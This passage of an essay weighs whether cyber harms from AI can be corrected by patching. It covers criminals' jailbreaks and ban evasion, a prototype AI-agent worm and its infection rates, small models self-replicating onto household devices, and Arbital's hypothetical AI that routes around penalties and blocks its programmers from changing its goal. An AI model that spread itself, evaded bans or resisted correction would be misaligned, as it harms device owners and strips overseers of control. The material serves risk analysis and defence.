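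In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a cyber-espionage group had used Claude to coordinate widely available hacking tools. The group was trying to run more attacks at once rather than invent new ones. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercrime forums, mentions a rebuttal pointing to the operation's high failure rate. It also notes that AI companies and security vendors generally don't release the data behind their reports, and that the security industry has an incentive to present small experiments as a major threat. The reports are good evidence that such misuse occurs, but they can't show how common it is.

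A ban is weaker than a patch because the banned user can open another account. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in chatbot accounts, along with requests for help in evading bans. Better safeguards work more like a patch, since once a company blocks a jailbreak, it stops working for everyone. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually worked for a week at most. Some turned to open-weight models, where an old jailbreak keeps working because nobody can update the copies people have downloaded. These models were generally slower and less capable, and they needed considerable computing resources.

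Open-weight models are a large gap in this process. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (working draft, 26 July 2026), Rescorla concludes that preventing sophisticated users from misusing AI isn't practical, because they can already obtain capable open-weight models. He adds that even when a company controls the model, it is unclear how well its safeguards can distinguish an attack from legitimate security research. Both may begin with the same search for flaws. Anthropic partly addresses this by adjusting Claude's safeguards for security professionals who apply for access.

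### More flaws found, and more exploited

AI greatly increased the number of published flaws in 2026. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). A separate count by CVE.ICU reached 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

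AI found many of these flaws in old code, where attackers might have found them first, and people have to find a flaw before they can repair it. The doubled total therefore doesn't mean that software became twice as dangerous. The number of flaws that attackers exploit is a better measure of the danger. VulnCheck puts the exploited share at about 1.4 percent and describes it as stable. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about 670 flaws in 2025 and about twice as many, 1,400, in 2026 up to mid-November.

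Other counts show a smaller rise. Cisco's security research unit, Talos, found that the number of published flaws rose 105 percent in a year, while additions to the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities rose only 37 percent (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). On those figures, the share of flaws that were exploited fell by about a third.

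Google's researchers published their own count in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that the researchers knew of 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about two thirds more per month. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gave Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100 percent. All the counts rose, but they come from different lists, so the true increase is uncertain. None of them measures the damage, because a flaw that attackers use against one company counts as much as one they use against thousands.

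Google's researchers attributed the increase mainly to attackers quickly turning serious known flaws into working attacks, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. They thought attackers might be using AI to compare patched and unpatched versions of programs. If so, it has become more important to install patches quickly, at a time when there are many more to install.

Microsoft averaged about 100 fixes a month before June 2026. Talos counted 975 flaws fixed in September and 1,415 in October, and *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports 1,093 in November. The October update fixed more flaws than Microsoft had fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year. Microsoft and Talos reported attacks on only five of the 3,483 flaws in these three updates, though that number could grow as attackers study the patches.

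Few security teams can test and install so many fixes at once. Tyler Reguly, of the security company Fortra, advised them to start with the 26 Microsoft flaws that had entered the US catalogue by October, as Krebs reported. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends setting priorities by evidence of exploitation, how exposed the affected systems are and what an attack would cost the business. This is a sensible use of limited time, but when teams wait for evidence of exploitation, somebody has usually been attacked before they treat a flaw as urgent.

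### Project Glasswing and the shortage of repairs

AI has made it easier to find flaws, but people still have to check the reports and release the repairs. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to find flaws in critical software. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without listing the flaws publicly. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and keeps a public ledger of those reports. In October it merged Glasswing and its programme for security professionals into three levels of access. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026) reported that experts still saw repair as the bottleneck.

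In early November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). On those figures, only about 4 percent of the reported flaws had been fixed. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (Patrick Garrity, VulnCheck, 2026) instead compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings and calls the result a "staggering failure".

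Garrity's comparison is too harsh, because most of the 37,966 were unreviewed candidates from an AI model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that external reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent of those. The ledger also leaves out repairs that partners make to their own products, and Garrity himself found 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic had discovered, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Even so, by the end of November Anthropic had confirmed patches for only 629 of 5,087 flaws, about 12 percent, across 680 open-source projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

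Maintainers have to confirm each reported flaw, repair it without breaking anything else and release a new version. Some reports waste their time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automated scanning service as not being vulnerabilities. They judged six to be of low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Anthropic says it will agree on a sustainable pace with maintainers before sending a project many reports.

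Between early September and early November, the ledger's count of duplicate findings rose from two to more than 1,600. Garrity had warned in September that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else will find and fix the same flaw. Some of these duplicates may be good news, since another researcher may already have had the flaw fixed. But they also support Anthropic's view that flaws no longer stay private for long, and the next person to find one may be an attacker.

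So far the backlog has not produced a wave of attacks. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that attackers had exploited 1 percent of AI-discovered flaws in general. It also reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping research more than exploitation. These low figures may partly reflect secrecy, because attackers can't read private reports. Anthropic plans to begin publishing overdue reports of serious flaws in January 2027, after giving the maintainers another 30 days. If attackers exploit many of these flaws before the maintainers can repair them, the backlog is more dangerous than the 2026 figures suggest.

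### What criminals do with AI

A flaw leads to harm only if somebody exploits it, so the effect of AI also depends on how criminals use it. Hughes and colleagues studied this in a paper that first appeared in March 2026. They searched CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels over more than 15 years. Their search terms included "Claude", "GPT" and "vibe coding", which means writing software by telling an AI in ordinary language what to do. They kept the 97,895 discussions that began from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, to 10 December 2025.

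They used software to sort these discussions by topic and then analysed 3,203 by hand. They chose 600 at random, half spread across forums and dates and half across topics. An AI model selected the other 2,603 as relevant to AI coding. About a fifth of its selections were irrelevant, and it nearly always put discussions in the wrong category, so the researchers ignored its categories. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

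Users of cybercrime forums showed plenty of interest in AI, but there was little sign that it had transformed cybercrime. Sellers advertised "Dark AI" chatbots supposedly made for crime, but users rarely described any success with them. People claiming to be the developers of one product admitted it was just an unrestricted version of ChatGPT. Skilled programmers saved some time on routine coding, while beginners did better with the ready-made attack scripts already circulating on the forums.

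The researchers found almost no discussion of using AI agents to run criminal operations, such as managing networks of hijacked computers or cashing out stolen money. AI made more difference in schemes that already relied on automation and large volume, including social media bots, some romance scams and websites that exist only to earn advertising money.

The study also explains how safeguards can work even when criminals keep getting around them. Blocking a jailbreak or shutting down a criminal service makes criminals lose time and money, even if a replacement appears within days, and many of their schemes earn little. Suppose a scam brings in $300 a week and costs $900 to automate with a particular jailbreak, so it breaks even after three weeks. If the AI company blocks the jailbreak after one week, the scammer has lost $600, even if a new jailbreak is already available.

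Hughes and colleagues argue that repeated interruptions of this kind prevent criminals from expanding their operations, and they cite earlier research on police action against services that knock websites offline for a fee. The argument works best for crimes with small profits. The researchers acknowledge that safeguards alone can't deter motivated attackers. Somebody who hopes to steal millions, or who wants destruction rather than money, may keep trying despite the interruptions.

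The researchers later extended their data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 discussions. From January, forum members had widely adopted Claude for coding, but mostly for ordinary programming tasks. Beginners still complained that they couldn't produce anything useful. Jailbreaks had become more elaborate as companies improved their safeguards. Forum members mentioned agents more often, but largely for boring administrative work and running bots. The researchers concluded that AI had still not seriously disrupted the hacking side of cybercrime.

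The original finding therefore held until at least July for the people the study covers, who talk on forums anyone can join. It is much weaker evidence about closed groups, organised gangs and states. Criminals might also keep a profitable method to themselves or discuss it on Discord or Telegram. Hughes and colleagues reply that a breakthrough would normally lead to a visible trade in tools and guides, which they did not find. In September, Google reported that attackers were getting better at using AI to exploit known flaws. That report came after the study's data ended, and it may concern more skilled attackers.

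### Whether AI favours attackers

Rescorla's assessment is less reassuring than the forum study's. He argues that attackers now have the advantage and may keep it for some time. AI models can examine more code than people can, and they don't get tired. Attackers have similar tools to defenders, so they are likely to find the same flaws. They can then use a flaw immediately, while defenders have to write a patch and get it to every user.

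One apparent counterexample is Mozilla, which used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla's Holley argues that the number of defects is finite, so AI will eventually allow developers to remove them. Rescorla accepts that this may happen in the long run but notes that Mozilla had early access to the model, which most defenders don't get.

He suggests that AI could also help by rewriting old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors. Such rewrites used to be prohibitively expensive, but Anthropic's Fable model helped port Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to one such language, Rust, in under two weeks. However, people can't easily review so much new code, so it's uncertain whether the result is more secure.

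The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Transformer in 2025 that AI would benefit defenders in the long run, because a defender who finds a flaw fixes it. He imagined that within ten years, the tools that turn code into finished programs would find flaws before release, but he called the period before then "kind of scary". Schneier and Rescorla therefore agree on much of what is likely to happen, and the main uncertainty is how long the dangerous period will last.

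There may be no single answer to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For instance, attackers need to succeed only once, but they may have to get through several layers of defence to do so. Lohn concluded that AI would help some aspects of defence and harm others. The answer also depends on whether advantage is measured by the cost of defence, the damage from attacks or the power to threaten an opponent. If companies spend twice as much on security and their losses stay the same, attackers have gained by the first measure but not by the second.

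Rescorla mostly considers what attackers could do, while the forum study by Hughes's team examines what a large group of criminals actually does. Both could be right if attackers have powerful tools that few criminals use well.

To decide between the two views, researchers would need to record when attackers first used each serious flaw, how many vulnerable computers were still unpatched on that date, and how much the victims lost. If attackers increasingly strike before most users have installed the patch, and losses rise as a result, the evidence supports Rescorla's view. If attackers get faster but losses stay roughly level, other obstacles are probably limiting crime, as the forum study suggests. As a rough baseline, John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI told Transformer in 2025 that the costliest cyberattack up to then was possibly NotPetya, at $10 billion, and that very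 large attacks more often cost hundreds of millions.

A different measurement would test Holley's claim that developers can eventually find nearly all the flaws. Suppose two teams search the same program independently and each finds 100 flaws. If 50 appear on both lists, each team has found roughly half of the flaws, and the program contains about 100 × 100/50 = 200. If only two appear on both lists, the estimate is 5,000. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The estimate is too low if both teams use similar AI models that find the same easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones. A large overlap would suggest that few flaws are left to find, but also that attackers probably know many of the flaws that defenders have found and not yet fixed.

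## Cyber harms that patching cannot contain

The case for correcting cyberattacks step by step depends on people noticing the harm, surviving it and being able to repair its cause. Some cyber harms do not meet these conditions.

### A worm that chooses its own way in

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. In 2017 a worm called WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Its makers had chosen in advance which flaw it would use, so it could not break into computers where that flaw had been patched.

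In June 2026 a team led by Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto described a prototype worm that does not depend on any particular flaw (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). An AI agent looks for a weakness in each machine and works out an attack to suit it. The team tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. The agent used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

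The researchers planted at least one weakness in every machine. Some were published software flaws, including the one WannaCry had used. Others were careless settings and default passwords, which the owner of each machine has to correct. In each of 15 runs, the researchers released the worm from one computer and left it alone for seven days.

| What the worm did | Average number of machines | Share of the 33 |
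|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained administrator access | 23.1 | 70% |
| Started a working copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper also says that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, which many news reports rounded to three-quarters. That percentage is 23.1 divided by 31.3, so it leaves out the machines whose weakness the worm never identified.

The agent gained administrator access in only 44 percent of single attempts, and most failures came from faulty attack code rather than a poor choice of method. But other copies of the worm could try again. If each attempt had an independent 44 percent chance of success, three attempts would succeed at least once 82 percent of the time, and five attempts 94 percent. The worm did worse than this in practice because its attacks on some machines failed repeatedly.

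The team also tested three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The agent could consult published information about these flaws and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An attacker therefore wouldn't have to wait for a newer model before exploiting a new flaw.

### Whether patching can stop such a worm

Page (2026) took the headline *'You can't patch your way out of it'* from a quotation about the worm. The paper makes the narrower claim that a patch closes one way in while the worm can look for others. People can still find a flaw and repair it successfully, but the repair no longer prevents the same harm from returning, so the last condition of the correction loop fails. A machine that its owner has cleaned may not stay clean, because copies elsewhere on the network can attack it again. AI companies can't cut the worm off either,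 because it runs its model on the computers it has taken over.

Papernot went further in The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), saying, "You have to have a perfectly secure system to defend against this." This is probably too strong, because whether a worm keeps spreading depends on how many new machines each copy infects on average. If each copy infects two more, one infection leads to 1,024 in the tenth generation. If defenders reduce the average to 0.9, an outbreak that starts with 100 machines infects about 1,000 in total and then dies out. They can do this without making any single machine perfectly secure. Papernot's advice to the public in a University of Toronto news article fits this view. He urged people to install updates and use strong passwords because "every door you close is one less way in."

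Defenders can also limit the worm's movement. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small sections, so that an infected machine can reach few others, and checking every request for access. Their test network had neither protection. Every machine could reach every other, which the paper describes as a worst case. The machines also had no antivirus software, active firewall or system for detecting intruders.

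The researchers acknowledge that the spread they measured may be faster than a real attacker could achieve at first. In the main runs, they supplied the model from a shared pool of processors, so the worm didn't have to set up its own copy on each suitable machine. When they tested that ability separately, the worm completed the whole process in 69 percent of 32 attempts. But they also deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so a criminal's version could be harder to detect.

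Security professionals disagreed about how far the result applies outside the laboratory. Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet said in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* that real networks are messy, with inconsistent settings and security tools that hinder attackers. He thought attackers were more likely to use AI to improve individual steps, such as writing deceptive emails or choosing which flaw to exploit. But messiness can also help attackers. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security pointed out in the same article that large companies tend to have old systems and unmanaged devices, where known weaknesses persist.

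The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network because the model had to reason at length about each target. That gives defenders time to notice it and respond, although the researchers expect this time to shrink as models and hardware improve. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved, called the work a "wake-up call" in Mogensen (2026), *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns*, and added that defenders can use the same kind of AI to find and fix weaknesses. The experiment is good evidence that removing one flaw may no longer stop a worm, but much weaker evidence that defenders can't contain one by removing many flaws and isolating infected machines.

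### Patches that nobody installs

WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that spread in 2017, exploited the same flaw. A patch had been available for months before either struck, but many of the computers at risk didn't have it.

Suppose a million computers share a flaw. Five percent can never receive a patch because nobody maintains their software, and each month owners patch half of the other computers that are still exposed. About 169,000 remain exposed after three months, 65,000 after six and 50,000 after a year. Faster patching would lower the early numbers, but the 50,000 computers that can't be patched would stay exposed until somebody replaced or disconnected them.

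HotHardware's *New AI Cyber Worm Thinks Up Its Own Attacks To Infect Computers* says that known flaws can stay open for months or years, though it gives no figures. The 2017 worms show that a delay of months can be enough for a global attack. A worm that can use newly published information about flaws makes any delay more dangerous, because attackers no longer need a skilled person to turn each announcement into a working attack.

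The problem is worse for cheap household devices. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) notes that manufacturers and owners patch smart televisions and similar devices less often and less rigorously than computers. Anthropic studied this risk in October 2026. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) concluded that small AI models might be only months from spreading by themselves across devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes.

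They based this forecast on how well models performed each step. A model with nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. If small models kept improving at their previous rate, they would reach that level by the end of 2026.

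The Toronto worm had already spread to most of a test network, while Anthropic's worm was still a forecast. The Toronto worm could infect smart devices, but those devices relied on infected machines with powerful graphics processors for their reasoning, so defenders could concentrate on finding and disconnecting those machines. Anthropic's worm would remove this weakness because its model would run on the household devices themselves.

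Anthropic's own experiment ran into significant difficulties, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic warns small AI models could self-replicate through IoT devices* (2026). Zhou and Freeman also expect such a worm to spread slowly, with infections doubling over days. If they doubled every three days, one infection would become a million in about 60 days. People could reverse the spread by cleaning a little more than a fifth of the infected devices each day.

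That would be hard to do in millions of homes. If an oven still bakes, its owner has little reason to suspect that it is attacking other devices, and its manufacturer may have stopped issuing updates. This sort of attack breaks two conditions of the correction loop, because the people who could act don't notice the harm and there may be nobody to supply a repair. A slow worm gives defenders more time only if somebody is watching for it. Internet providers could perhaps watch for unusual traffic and disconnect the devices that send it.

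### A weakness that many systems share

Patching one program does little if the weakness lies in mathematics that thousands of programs share. Encryption keeps messages private, and digital signatures prove who sent a file and that nobody has changed it. Both rely on mathematical problems that attackers can't solve in any practical amount of time. A bank, a hospital and a messaging app may all use the same algorithm. If somebody learns to break it, all three are vulnerable, even if their programmers made no mistakes.

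On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies said they were not an immediate threat to the public, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took this as a strong sign that cryptography was not about to collapse suddenly. The statement doesn't name the algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't yet judge how much work an attack would take.

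Waiting for attacks before responding would be a poor strategy against codebreaking. Victims might not notice the attack, because a spy who decrypts an intercepted message leaves the original where it was, and the sender has no damaged computer to investigate. A repair also can't make a secret private again once somebody has read it. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, and a new algorithm protects only the messages that people send after adopting it.

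This makes timing important. Suppose a hospital will switch algorithms in six months and wants each record to stay secret for ten years after it is sent. A record sent the day before the switch is safe only if the old algorithm withstands attack for the next ten and a half years. If the hospital delayed the switch by another three years, the old algorithm would have to withstand attack for thirteen and a half years.

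Broken digital signatures could compromise patching itself. Computers check these signatures to confirm that a software update comes from its maker, so an attacker who could forge one could pass off malicious software as a patch. It's unclear from the joint statement whether the weaknesses affect signatures of this kind, but the possibility shows why people can't count on being able to patch after every attack.

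The companies and the US government instead want to replace the vulnerable algorithms before anyone exploits them. The replacements, called post-quantum algorithms, were designed to resist quantum computers. They rely on different mathematics, and the newly found weaknesses do not affect them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already adopted standards for them. On 2 December the government urged organisations to switch as soon as possible, and eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned, and to finish critical systems before then.

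In Wildavsky's terms, this is anticipation, and it comes unusually close to meeting his strict conditions. The companies know which algorithms to replace and what to replace them with, though they don't know exactly when an attack would become possible. They also don't have to guess who the attackers will be or what they will want.

The replacements could have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using the Mythos Preview model had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers. The finding put no production system at risk. Cryptographers expect to learn from such failures, and they trust an algorithm only after many people have tried and failed to break it. This trial and error is safe as long as it happens before the public depends on the algorithm.

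The day after the HAWK announcement, Willison (2026) wrote that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding weaknesses, because the internet was already moving from old cryptographic algorithms to new ones. Willison made an exception for the possibility that AI might undermine all the hard problems on which cryptography relies. In that case there would be nothing suitable to switch to, and neither patching nor early replacement would help.

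### Very large losses that people survived

A cyberattack can cause an enormous loss and still leave people able to recover. On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. AP's *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026) reported that the thieves took most of the money in about 20 minutes and that the theft was the largest in cryptocurrency on record. Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals and worked with partners to freeze roughly $3 billion of the affected assets.

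Two days later, the exchange said it held enough of the same currencies to cover 90 percent of the missing assets and promised to reimburse its customers in full, according to Condon's *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026). EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reported that Binance later said it had replenished 98 percent of the affected token assets by 31 October. Binance noticed the loss almost immediately, had enough money to survive it and was able to investigate.

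But people can see and survive a harm without learning enough to prevent a repetition, or even a larger harm. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it also blamed for stealing $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The blockchain analysis firm TRM said several features of the two attacks matched. The later theft was about four times as large, even though the industry had had 20 months to study the earlier one.

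Part of the reason may be that the attackers relied heavily on deceiving people. Binance's investigation described a months-long intrusion that included a fake recruitment process, a tampered download for software developers and the misuse of an internal AI tool. Constantin's (2026) headline was *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. Binance can remove the tampered software and restrict the AI tool, but no patch will stop every employee from believing a convincing recruiter.

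It is unclear how much AI contributed to the theft. Binance said that the attackers had used its AI tool on their way to the devices of engineers who worked on its digital wallets. The tool may have helped them without being essential, since the same group had already stolen $1.5 billion from Bybit and clearly had considerable skill. The Binance case is therefore stronger evidence about how much a victim can withstand than about what AI adds to an attack.

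Worms have caused losses of a similar size. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both could have been far worse. WannaCry contained an accidental "kill switch" that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to limit the damage to Ukraine. They estimate that worst-case versions of the two worms might have cost around $100 billion. That would be a terrible loss, but only about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output.

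They identify the difficulty of developing "elite exploits" as a main obstacle to more such attacks. These exploits target widely used software, spread without any action by the user and give the attacker extensive control. WannaCry and NotPetya used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security then made this much harder, and states carried out the major attacks of later years. This history supports the case for trial and error, although AI could reverse some of the progress in security.

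Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers working alone to develop an elite exploit within three months. In that scenario, the respondents' median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These figures are rough, because the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents per round and took place before Anthropic developed Mythos. By these estimates, the damage would be serious and growing, but limited to well short of ruin.

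The Toronto worm might not need an elite exploit because it could use many ordinary weaknesses instead. This flexibility would make it slower, at least with the model the researchers tested. A worm as flexible as this one and as fast as WannaCry would be considerably more dangerous than either.

Financial estimates also leave out some of the worst harm. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The article mentioned hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. After an attack, a hospital can restore its computers and society can learn from what happened, but neither helps patients who died because the computers were down.

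### Where correction still works

Ordinary attacks on supported software remain the easiest to correct, even when they are expensive. Defenders can probably also contain a worm that adapts to each machine if they isolate infected machines and close weaknesses faster than it finds new ones. Trial and error works much less well for a failure in shared cryptography, because the first successful attack might go unnoticed and expose secrets that no later repair can protect. It would also be inadequate if an attack disabled so many essential services at once that people could no longer organise a response.

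The argument's first premise, that cyber harms are visible, survivable and repairable, is therefore too broad. Of these three claims, the evidence best supports survivability. For the comparison with broad goals, whether people can still respond after the first serious failure matters more than whether a patch exists.

Containment also depends on whether defenders control something that every attack needs. The Toronto worm could choose its own methods, as an agent with a broad goal can, but it always needed a vulnerable computer that it could reach over a network, so defenders could block its path without knowing which weakness it would try next. An agent told to make its user rich by any means doesn't need to stay on one network, or even to attack computers. If it does steal money, the harm may also extend beyond the victim's loss. Experts cited by AP say North Korea uses illicit cyber activity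 to help fund its nuclear programme, so a theft that an exchange survives can still contribute to a much larger danger.

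## Why blocking one method does not stop an agent with a broad goal

When defenders block one method available to an agent with a broad goal, the harm they prevent depends largely on how well the agent's next-best method works.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes what may happen when people correct an agent by forbidding one bad method at a time. The agent searches for the action that best serves its goal and finds X. Its designers add a penalty that makes X unattractive. The agent searches again with the same goal, and the best remaining action may be very similar to X but not covered by the penalty. Whatever made X effective probably makes similar actions effective too.

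The entry's main example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers give it more computing power. It now understands the world well enough to think of giving people heroin, and it starts planning to do so. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from its score whenever it administers heroin. Then the AI becomes slightly more intelligent, thinks of more options, and the same thing happens again.

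| What the programmers penalise | What the AI plans next |
|---|---|
| Giving people heroin | Giving people cocaine |
| Giving people any drug on the list of prohibited drugs | Inventing a happiness drug that isn't on the list |
| Forcing any psychoactive drug on people | Building a separate machine to administer heroin |
| Any machine forcing heroin on people | Paying humans to administer it |
| Anyone giving people such drugs against their will | Advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily |
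| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Helping landladies with the garbage again |

The programmers seem to have succeeded, but the AI keeps getting more capable until it can prevent them from changing its goal. It then finds another option, which is to alter people's brains so that they produce extreme amounts of their own opiates, and to look after the twitching bodies.

In round i, the AI has an objective U_i, and its best available plan is X_i. The programmers add a penalty P_i, which is negative for the plans they want to exclude and zero for all others, so the new objective is U_i + P_i. For a while the best remaining plan is harmless. When the AI becomes able to carry out more plans, it finds X_(i+1), which resembles X_i but narrowly avoids the penalty. A test right after the penalty is added therefore provides little evidence of how the AI will behave once it can do more. For this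 reason, Arbital raises the concern that developers who only remove today's visible problems will not end up with safe advanced systems.

Alignment researchers call a problem "patch-resistant" if simple fixes tend to make it reappear somewhere else. The label means that the obvious fixes probably won't solve the problem, though it may still be solvable.

When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses similarly move to the nearest thing that is still legal. Douglas Lenat's computer program Eurisko did the same in the early 1980s, when it designed fleets for a naval wargame. It found that damaged warships could swap places with ships held in the rear as fuel tenders, which the rules allowed but players had hardly ever done. The tournament's directors made the swap slower, but by Lenat's account, the rule changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank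 itself so that it wouldn't slow down the rest of the fleet.

### When to expect the problem

One of Arbital's three preconditions for this problem is that the agent chooses actions by their consequences, or searches in some other way that can find a similar action when the first is unavailable. An agent that only follows a fixed procedure will stop when somebody blocks a step.

The agent must also be working in a domain with too many alternatives for people to list. For example, nobody can check every chemical, business or trick that might replace heroin. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet this condition, because if a program may not play in the centre, anyone can check the other eight squares and confirm that none is equivalent to the centre.

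The last precondition is that people can't describe exactly to the AI what they value. Chess is too complicated for people to identify every good move, but a chess program can recognise checkmate exactly, so its designers don't need an endless list of forbidden moves. By contrast, "poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it covers is very complicated to describe. Similarly, "make people happy, but not in a bad way" sounds simple because the listener already knows a lot about what counts as bad.

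A broad goal pursued by any means easily meets the first two conditions if the agent is capable enough. The third applies a little differently to misuse. Defenders can recognise theft without a complete account of human values, and they can ban it in general terms. But they have difficulty recognising a new form of theft while it is happening, particularly when each step looks like ordinary business.

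### Close substitutes and shared bottlenecks

Suppose an agent has four unlawful ways to make money, worth 100, 97, 95 and 60 to its user, and the best lawful way is worth 10. If defenders block the most valuable unlawful way, the agent switches to the next one, which is worth only 3 less.

| Unlawful routes blocked | Value of the best route left | Loss to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
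| The best one | 97 | 3 |
| The best two | 95 | 5 |
| The best three | 60 | 40 |
| All four | 10 | 90 |

The agent's loss is always the value of the best route overall minus the value of the best route that remains, so blocking routes does little while the remaining ones are nearly as good. Blocking can still work if there are few routes, though it may look less effective at first than it is. In this example, the first two blocks together reduce the value the agent can get by 5, and the third reduces it by another 35. But if the agent then discovers a new route worth 98, its total loss falls from 40 to 2.

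A small loss can be enough to stop somebody with a small profit margin, as with the petty criminals in the forum study by Hughes's team. For example, an agent might bring in 100 by the best method and 97 by the second-best. If running the agent costs 98, blocking the best method turns a profit of 2 into a loss of 1 and ends the scheme. If running it costs 5, the same block only cuts the profit from 95 to 92.

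The value to the user also doesn't measure the harm to everyone else. The first route might be to defraud a bank, and the second to blackmail hospital patients. Blocking the first would then reduce the value the agent achieves by 3 and could make the outcome worse.

Now suppose that all four unlawful routes need the same payout account to receive the money. If defenders block the account, they block all four routes, and the agent loses 90. The account is a shared bottleneck, meaning a resource or step that every harmful route requires. As with the Toronto worm, defenders who control the bottleneck don't need to know which route the agent will choose.

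Blocking a bottleneck works only if the bottleneck has no close substitute. If the agent can use a different account for a fee of 4, blocking the first account makes it lose only 4. Blocking can also hurt innocent people. If the lawful route also needs the account, the agent loses all 100, and an honest business that relies on the same service might too.

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested a very strong bottleneck, a check that every action had to pass before it took effect, in a simulated town of AI agents. They used Grok models because Grok agents had been the most violent in an earlier simulation. When the check rejected all crimes, it stopped 341 attempts over 18 runs, and no crimes occurred. When the researchers instead let crimes happen and punished the offender afterwards, the same agent usually offended again within about an hour of simulated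 time.

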